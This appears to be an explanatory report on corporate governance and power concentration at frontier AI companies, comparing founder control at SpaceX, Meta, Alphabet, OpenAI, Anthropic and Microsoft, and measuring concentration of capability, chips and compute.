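# Do founder-controlled AI companies concentrate power more than nonprofit or public institutions would?

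## What do "founder control" and "concentration of power" mean for an AI company?

Only a few companies, known as frontier companies, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company in which Elon Musk now also develops AI. In several of them, founders can outvote all other shareholders combined. Critics say this gives founders private power, almost impossible to remove, over a technology that may transform society. Others worry less because competition limits what each company can do. A nonprofit organisation or government agency in control of the technology would also have power over it, so the question is whether founders have more power or face weaker checks.

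Founder control is the power of one or more founders to decide shareholder votes or board elections, regardless of how much of the company's value they own.

### From shares to the chief executive

Shareholders elect a company's directors but do not run the company themselves, even when they own most of it. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, they ordinarily vote once a year, and under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, the candidates with the most votes win. The board then manages the business or directs those who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board also chooses the chief executive unless the bylaws provide otherwise. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors between elections without giving a reason. Some companies slow this down by electing only a third of the board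 each year, so even a majority holder may need two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

A controlling founder therefore exercises power through the board, either by choosing directors or because the directors know the founder could replace them. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware judge's opinion, describes how the board of Allegro Development Corporation dismissed its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen, and installed a successor, even though Klaassen held a majority of the votes. Klaassen went to court, arguing that he was still chief executive and that he had since used his votes to remove two directors and fill three seats. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (Delaware Litigation, 2015) reports another dispute, in which a majority holder tried to bypass the board and appoint officers directly, and the court struck down the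 attempt.

Most listed companies give each share one vote. Supervoting shares carry more, typically ten and sometimes 50, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokerage regulator. If a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, and those ten carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. That is enough to elect the whole board, though the founder still has a claim on only 10% of the company's value. If a bad decision costs the company $100 million, the other shareholders bear $90 million of the loss, even though they could not have outvoted the founder.

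If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares, and those shares carry *k* votes each while all others carry one, the founder holds *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs a little over 9% of the shares for a majority; with 50 votes a share, about 2%.

Selling new shares to raise capital can reduce the founder's control. If the company in the example sells 20 more ordinary shares, the founder has 100 of 210 votes, or 47.6%, and loses the majority. If the new shares carry no votes, however, the founder keeps 52.6% of the votes while owning 8.3% of the company. In *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman name Alphabet and Snap among the companies that have issued such shares. A company can also separate voting power from economic ownership without having separate share classes. At Bumble, a share carries ten votes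 while a designated "principal stockholder" owns it and one vote otherwise, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Misalignment Under the Radar*.

The gaps between ownership and voting power at real companies are wide. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put Musk's share of SpaceX at about 42% of the cash flow and more than 80% of the votes. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, reports that the fund manager BlackRock holds a 6.1% stake in Alphabet, worth roughly $130 billion, but has 2.5% of the votes.

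A founder can also have control with less than half the votes. In the example, the founder with 47.6% wins any board election in which at least 11 of the other 110 votes are not cast. Under the Delaware Code, someone with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority is a controlling stockholder if the two together give them power equivalent to a majority of the votes.

Running a company is different from controlling its votes. Michelotti (2025) points out in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* that Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold over half of Alphabet's votes while Sundar Pichai runs it. Musk runs Tesla, but every share there has one vote, and Adams and Ferreira quote him complaining that he did not want to build "a robot army" at the company and then lose his post.

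### Four forms of control

A founder-controlled company is one in which the founders have the deciding vote. Nasdaq defines a controlled company as a listed company in which one holder or group has more than 50% of the votes for directors (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2009). Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. Founder control has limits, since founders with ample votes have resigned under pressure, and some supervoting shares lose their extra votes after a set number of years.

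In a widely held company, no person or group has enough votes to decide alone. Apple's largest shareholders in mid-2025, according to Michelotti's figures, were the fund managers Vanguard, with 8.76%, and BlackRock, with 6.94%. Such companies are still not democracies, since, as Davis observes, boards nominate their own candidates, who almost always run unopposed. But outside shareholders can try to assemble a majority when things go badly. In 2021 a tiny fund called Engine No. 1 got three dissident directors onto Exxon's board because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted with it. A coalition like that cannot outvote a founder who holds 52.6% of the votes.

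A nonprofit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits. It may earn a surplus, but the law forbids it to pay that surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* credits the legal scholar Henry Hansmann with the leading explanation of why such organisations exist, which he called contract failure. When buyers or donors cannot judge what they are getting, they have more reason to trust a supplier whose managers cannot keep the money saved by cheating them. The constraint does not determine who controls the nonprofit. In a Delaware corporation without stock, the usual legal form for a nonprofit, each member has one vote unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Control may rest with thousands of voting members or with a handful of directors who choose their own successors.

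Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* distinguishes private nonprofits from governmental enterprises, a distinction that also matters here. A public institution is a body that a government owns or sets up by law, such as a national laboratory, and whose heads answer to ministers, legislators or a head of state. In a democracy those officials ultimately answer to voters, but autocracies also have public institutions, and their rulers answer to nobody.

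A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors who approve a sale of control need not maximise shareholder value (Wachtell Lipton, 2026).

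The public has no vote in a public benefit corporation (PBC) and no right to sue it. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company of shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over how the board balances shareholders' interests with the public's. A founder with 52.6% of the votes can elect the board just as in an ordinary corporation. According to Cooley, Delaware has not required a supermajority vote to give up PBC status since 2020. That founder could therefore drop it with the board's agreement, unless the charter requires a larger majority. A PBC can thus be controlled by its founder, widely held, or answerable to another body. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's.

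### Power over what?

Votes give a founder power over a company, but arguments about founders tend to shift from that power to larger kinds. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. *The AI Power Disparity Index* cites both Weber's definition and the political scientist Robert Dahl's, which says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Both definitions raise the question of whom the founder has power over, and for the founder of an AI company there are at least four answers.

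Power over the company itself means being able to choose its directors and, through them, its chief executive and policies. Supervoting shares give their holder only this kind of power, which even the founder of a failing start-up may have in full.

A company has market power when it can set terms for customers, suppliers and rivals, which depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which governments and whole industries cannot do without one company's models or compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI). Even the largest companies are some way from dominating the entire economy. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that none earns as much as 1% of GDP.

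Power over politics means influence on laws, on the officials who enforce them and on what the public believes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a firm with market power has the means and the incentive to seek political influence, and that the two kinds of power then reinforce each other.

Control of an AI company also brings power through the AI system itself. Whoever controls a model decides what it refuses to do, whose instructions it puts first, and which version the public gets while the company uses a stronger one internally. At present this power resembles an editor's or a software supplier's, but it would grow if AI took over much of the work that people do. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar argues that automation could lower the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces.

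Other schemes, such as the one in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), classify power by its means, as economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative or physical. This helps show how an actor gets its way. Classifying power by what the actor controls shows that votes matter for deciding who runs the company. The company's power over markets, governments and users depends on its size and technology, and a widely held company can have just as much of both.

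Michelotti's essay slides from Mark Zuckerberg's control of more than 60% of Meta's votes to his platforms' influence over billions of people. His votes give him the final say at Meta, but they cannot explain the company's reach, since Apple and Amazon, which the essay cites as companies with one vote per share, are also giants. Founder control does determine whose judgement and whims guide the use of that reach.

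### Concentration inside organisations and across them

Concentration can also mean two things. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes them in the case of capital, where the pools of capital can get larger or fewer people can make the decisions about each pool. AI capability can concentrate in the same two ways, and one can happen without the other.

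Power can be concentrated across organisations or within one, and a single change can increase the first while reducing the second. For example, five equal firms might hold all of a country's frontier AI, each controlled by a single founder. If the government merged them into one agency run by nine overseers who decide by majority, the largest share of capability held by any organisation would rise from 20% to 100%, but decisions inside that organisation would need the agreement of five people instead of one.

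Which arrangement is more dangerous depends on the risk in question. One reckless founder out of five is enough to release a harmful model, while the agency would need five reckless overseers. But the agency's customers have no alternative if it turns them away, whereas a customer refused by one founder can try the other four. The nine overseers also share power only if they can disagree without risking their jobs. If a president appoints them and can dismiss them at will, one person controls the entire capability, while each founder controls only a fifth of it.

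Definitions of the problem often cover either how much power an organization holds or how many people control it, but not both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is concerned with power and resources that gather in "certain entities or groups", especially the owners of powerful AI, but not with how many people make the decisions within each. Critics of supervoting shares count the people who decide inside a company and take its size as given. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that companies come to concentrate power through advantages in data and compute, while states do so through surveillance and automated government. Spreading the technology widely is not a sure remedy, because it creates the problem of monitoring many holders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating the technology nor spreading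 it is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether anyone can contest the decisions.

### What to compare founder control with

A fair comparison changes only who is in control and keeps the models, the data centres and the need for money the same. Meta has more power than a small research charity, but nearly all of that difference comes from size. The alternative to founder control should also be one that could actually exist.

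Imagined alternatives to founder control tend to fail on funding. A nonprofit cannot sell investors a claim on its surplus. Hansmann (1980), in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, even justified the tax exemption of nonprofits as compensation for their difficulty in raising capital. A nonprofit that wanted to build frontier AI would have to stay small and leave the field to others, or find very large donors, lenders or commercial partners, who would then gain power over it. Aran and Pollman describe how this works in start-ups, where venture capitalists often get more influence from their ability to withhold the next round of money than from their votes. A public institution can draw on taxes instead, but the government that funds it also controls the police and the army. A comparison that counts only the power of the formal controllers, and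 not that of the funders, will therefore understate how much nonprofits and public institutions concentrate power.

Comparing founder-controlled companies with widely held ones makes it hard to isolate the effect of founder control. Removing a founder's supervoting shares may change more than the distribution of votes. Adams and Ferreira point out that founders who cannot keep control may raise less money from the public. Existing companies also differ in other ways. Among American firms going public, the share with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. The recent ones are mostly founder-led technology firms backed by venture capital, and they were larger at listing than firms with equal votes. Adams and Ferreira call their evidence descriptive for this reason. When founder-controlled companies behave differently from the rest, the cause may be founder control or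 the kind of company in which founders manage to keep it.

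## Who can overrule or dismiss the people running the leading AI companies?

Directors can dismiss a chief executive who has lost their support, unless he can replace them first. The founders of SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have the power to replace directors. At Microsoft, only a broad coalition of shareholders can do so, and at OpenAI, the power belongs to a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has split the power between its seven founders and an independent trust.

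### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Musk has firmer control of his company than any other founder in the industry. His SpaceX shares carry ten votes each, which gives him more than 80% of the votes by Adams and Ferreira's figures. He can elect every director, and he is also chief executive. He could sell three-quarters of his 42% stake and still have a majority of the votes if the other shareholders had only one-vote shares.

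Musk reportedly also has a veto over his own removal, which would give him more protection than his votes alone. Klaassen had no such veto at Allegro, and used his majority of the votes only after the directors had dismissed him. Directors who needed Musk's consent could not dismiss him by surprise.

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. (Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the package.) The move affects shareholders' ability to sue more than their voting power. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares, or $30 billion worth in a $1 trillion company, before they bring a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Texas also requires two-thirds of the votes for a charter amendment unless the charter sets a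 lower threshold, but Musk has enough votes either way.

Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and he holds about 60% of the votes with only about 13% of the company's shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. He could sell about 30% of his holding and still have a majority. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then dismiss the board. Other shareholders cannot pass a resolution that he opposes. Meta pushed back for years against activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and the activists could not have won without his votes.

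Zuckerberg's extra votes have no end date, though a share generally loses its extra votes when he sells it. Under Meta's charter, if the ten-vote shares no longer made up a majority of the vote, the board would divide into three groups with staggered terms. Shareholders could then outvote the founder, but replacing the board would take them longer.

Page and Brin together have a similar majority at Alphabet, also through ten-vote shares with no end date, but neither has a majority alone. They must agree to impose a decision on the other shareholders. If they disagree, the outside shareholders decide between them. Both sit on the board, but Pichai has been chief executive since 2019. His position is weaker than Zuckerberg's because the board can dismiss him and he lacks the votes to replace the directors. If the board wanted to keep him and the founders did not, the founders could elect a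 different board.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has one class of shares with one vote each, and its shareholders elect the whole board every year. Co-founder Bill Gates left the board in 2020 and owns only about 1% of the company. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the shareholders can vote out the directors. Neither Nadella nor the directors have a block of votes large enough to prevent this.

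The shareholders rarely use this power. Microsoft's largest shareholders are fund managers who each hold less than a tenth of the votes, so removing Nadella against the board's wishes would take a campaign like Engine No. 1's at Exxon, but far larger. It would be difficult, though no single person could block it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

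The Foundation had a stake of about 26% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and a later published figure is 22.5%. Both can be right, since the stake would shrink by that much if the Foundation sold nothing and the company issued about 16% more shares to others. An ordinary shareholder would lose influence through such dilution, but the Foundation still appoints the whole board.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, lacks the voting majority to replace directors who turn against him. The outside investors do not choose the directors either. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of the company after the reorganisation, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but has no right to appoint anyone to the board.

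The Foundation is less independent of the company than its powers suggest. At the reorganisation, all but one of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they could not have dismissed that whole board without removing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. That committee can halt a model's release, so it can overrule Altman on that decision without dismissing him.

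The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and no shareholder or member can vote them out. The main outside check comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reached an agreement with OpenAI on its structure in October 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify that agreement should the company's structure make it hard to go public at a good valuation. Altman's position also depends on informal support. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within days.

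### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, predates the founders' voting majority. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The lawyers who designed it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that its power would grow until it elected most of the board. By February 2026 it had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

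According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, common stockholders elected two directors shortly before the listing (Dario and Daniela Amodei), investors with voting preferred stock elected one (Yasmin Razavi), and the trust elected the rest. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

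The new charter created five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of seven directors |
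| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

The general vote now fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders decide that vote through their Class F share. Preferred investors used to fill one of those three seats, and its holder was the only director outside investors had chosen for themselves. They lost that seat when the company listed, while the trust kept its four.

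Some of the largest shareholders have no vote. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, all in nonvoting Class N shares. Both also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, and suppliers' contracts can give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic may draw on promised financing. Zinner adds that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become voting Class A shares. This would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders, because Class A shares are capped at 49.9% of the total vote.

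### How Anthropic's seven founders vote

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela, its president; Christopher Olah; Jared Kaplan; Tom Brown; Sam McCandlish; and Jack Clark. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei cannot do so alone, whereas at SpaceX and Meta one person decides.

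The founders also own ordinary shares. After the listing, each held about 3.2% of Class A shares and 1.6% of the total general vote, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the general vote while owning about 10% of the equity.

That gap could grow much wider, because the founders can give away most of their equity without losing control. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave them with about 2% of the company at its present size. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would control 50.1% of the vote with about 0.2% of the equity. Ordinary supervoting shares would need about 500 votes each to give so small a stake a majority, while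 Zuckerberg's carry ten. Dario Amodei also has permanent proxies to vote some 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants.

Issuing new shares does not dilute Class F either, so the founders keep their majority no matter how much stock the company sells to pay for compute.

The founders can lose control for a time if they disagree. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, it passes with 60% of the total vote. The public shareholders, along with the founders voting their own stock, have then in effect decided the outcome. This cannot happen when all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, but it could if one abstained or left.

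### Could Anthropic's trust dismiss the chief executive?

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It acts through the directors it elects and removes (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Anthropic's listing documents also give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees who objected to a model's release would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or install directors who would.

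To replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, the trust would need the votes of four of the seven directors. The Amodeis hold two of the three seats the trust doesn't control, and the founders choose who fills the third. If those three directors backed Dario Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. The trust could replace any of its own directors who refused, but Zinner reports that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval. Whoever gives that approval can block the fourth director, leaving the trust one vote short of a majority.

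A vacancy would have the same effect. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the directors it had elected made up half of a six-member board. They could not have outvoted the other three, and as loops reads the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie.

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and shareholders have no vote. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. In October the trust had four members and one empty seat. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so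 half of the trustees had very little experience of overseeing the company.

The independent trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company on Nasdaq, as KSL reports, and so exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, a place on that committee. The committee receives notice of new trustees, which gives her a chance to object before an appointment takes effect, though not a veto.

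### Could Anthropic's founders overrule the trust?

The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with the Class F share alone, and they would struggle to rewrite the charter on their own. Under Delaware's default rules, an amendment needs approval from the board and a majority of the shareholder votes, and a class of shares votes separately on any change that would harm its special rights. The founders can supply or withhold the shareholder majority, but the trust elects most of the board and can ordinarily protect its own share, so each side can block amendments the other wants.

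The founders may be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which bases this conclusion on the October prospectus. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which count only on specified matters. By the newsletter's account, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. Outside shareholders therefore cannot gain the votes for an override by buying shares, and the employees who have pledged the most hold most of the employee votes.

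Before the listing, Anthropic's investors reportedly had an override of their own, which Fortune describes as a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of them end the arrangement. The writer known as loops found no such power in the charter, which required the trust's consent even to convert its share into common stock, and inferred that the power must be in the trust's own agreement. The trust's protection against outside shareholders therefore depends on that agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

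Commentators disagree about who really runs Anthropic. KSL ranks the founders second to the trust in board elections, which is correct by number of seats. The thezvi newsletter expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. That view is persuasive if employees would side with the founders in a serious dispute, as most of OpenAI's staff did with Altman in 2023. But if the founders needed employees' support to override the trust, they would still be more restrained than Zuckerberg is at Meta, because they would have to persuade a large group of people who could refuse.

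### When Anthropic's special votes lapse

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share goes away once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. There is no fixed end date, so the seven could stay for decades.

Control could become more concentrated before it lapses. With three founders left, two would be a majority of the LLC and could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The Straits Times reported that a September draft also counted founders' "successors" towards the minimum. If successors can take the founders' places, the Class F share could outlast all seven founders.

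When Class F ends, Class E will end too, along with the override that thezvi describes. Ordinary shareholders would then decide the general vote, but KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect at once. The trust would keep its four seats because its Class T share has no end date, so even a buyer who acquired every Class A share would face a board whose majority answered to the trustees. Anthropic would then resemble OpenAI, with a self-selecting body in charge of the board and no founder able to outvote the other shareholders.

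### Which companies do their founders control?

Musk has legal control of SpaceX, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Page and Brin jointly control Alphabet. Anthropic's founders also meet the definition of founder control because they decide the general shareholder vote. But their control is incomplete, since they cannot elect a majority of the board by themselves.

Altman does not legally control OpenAI. He has had great power in practice, as his return in 2023 showed, but that power depends on the continued support of directors and staff. The Foundation could withdraw that support at any time without amending any charter. Microsoft is not founder-controlled, either legally or in practice.

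| Company | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change the charter | When special votes lapse | Founder control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, with over 80% of votes | The board, but Musk reportedly has a veto | The board with Musk's votes | No end date reported | In law, one founder |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of votes | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board with Zuckerberg's votes | No end date; generally lost when he sells | In law, one founder |
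| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which the two can replace | The board with the founders' votes | No end date; generally lost when they sell | In law, two founders under a hired chief executive |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; the founders decide the other three | The board; the trust needs all four of its directors if the other three object | Ordinarily the board with the founders' votes, and the trust for changes to its own rights | Class F: when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days; Class T: never | In law over general votes, but not over the board majority |
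| OpenAI | The Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace | The board and the Foundation, within the agreement with the attorneys general | No end date | Not in law; strong influence in practice |
| Microsoft | All shareholders, one vote per share | The board | The board with a shareholder majority | No special votes | None |

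## How concentrated are AI capability, computing power and capital?

Votes decide who runs an AI company, but the power that comes with the job depends on how much of the world's AI the company has. Researchers measure that by how capable its models are, how much computing power it owns or uses, and how much money it can raise and earn. The degree of concentration depends on the measure. A new model becomes the most capable every couple of months, but five companies own most of the chips, and the cost of the largest computing clusters has been doubling about once a year.

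### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the results. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index would rise to 3,400. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

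Measured market concentration depends on which products count as part of the same market, which is hard to settle for AI. A software firm looking for a coding assistant and a student using a free chatbot may have quite different suppliers to choose from. Google also uses AI inside its search and advertising businesses, where nobody buys the AI separately. A company's share of the world's AI chips doesn't measure its market share, because chips are an input and two companies with equal numbers of chips may sell very different amounts.

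Even with perfect data, the HHI would leave out much that matters here, including changes in which firms lead and who makes the decisions inside each one. If the four firms swapped market shares every month, the index would stay at 3,000. Five equal firms score 2,000, and a public agency that absorbed all five would score 10,000, whether one person ran it or nine overseers had to vote on its decisions.

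### How long does anyone stay ahead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

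That count is of models, though, and a company's new model can replace its own previous one in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. According to Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI also had the top model for nearly the whole year from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

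The leads were often tiny. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 in October 2025 with 150.5 points against 150.0, although the confidence interval for each ran from about 147 to more than 156. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, effectively a tie. The seven-week figure therefore exaggerates how often one company displaces another. But a customer who left the leader in June 2026 would have given up very little, and that limits the leader's power more than the turnover does.

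AI capability is also concentrated geographically. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

### How far behind are the models anyone can run?

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so other people can run and alter them. Once a model is published, its developer cannot withdraw it or decide who uses it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading companies' models is therefore a rough measure of how long those companies can keep a capability to themselves.

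Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The delay grew to six months if they required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. An earlier analysis found a three-month delay for January 2023 to October 2025.

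The real delay may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch AI cannot test them. The delay also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months for the same field.

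A fair estimate is thus that a capability stays exclusive for about half a year. This substantially limits any one company's power to withhold a technology, whoever controls the company. It does less to limit a company whose advantage comes from always being half a year ahead. In early 2026 the gap averaged eight points on the index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The limit also depends on a small number of developers continuing to publish their models. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 data came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, any of which could keep its next model closed.

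### Who owns the chips?

Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than the lead in AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

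These are estimates, because few companies publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI starts from the chip makers' sales and divides them among the buyers using financial filings, capital spending and analysts' reports. It converts different chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents by their advertised speed, which may differ from their speed in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports the least certainty about who bought Nvidia's chips before 2024. Those purchases made up much of the stock in early 2024, so the 63% and the size of the increase are less certain than the 71%.

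OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, and depending on suppliers limits what their boards can decide alone. Because many chip owners rent their chips to other companies, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers used in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Who controls the company now |
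|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Page and Brin, through Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Founders decide the general vote; the trust elects the board majority |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Musk |

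The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is working out how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI laboratory rather than to advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Google owned about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, so the five developers' share was roughly 30%. Most AI computing power was used for something other than building or running frontier models. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories' share could become much larger within a few years, because their computing power has been growing faster than the world's.

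### Private and public computing power

Governments and universities used to own the largest supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if its AI chips were on a single site and it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from 40% to 80% over the period, and the public sector's fell below 20%.

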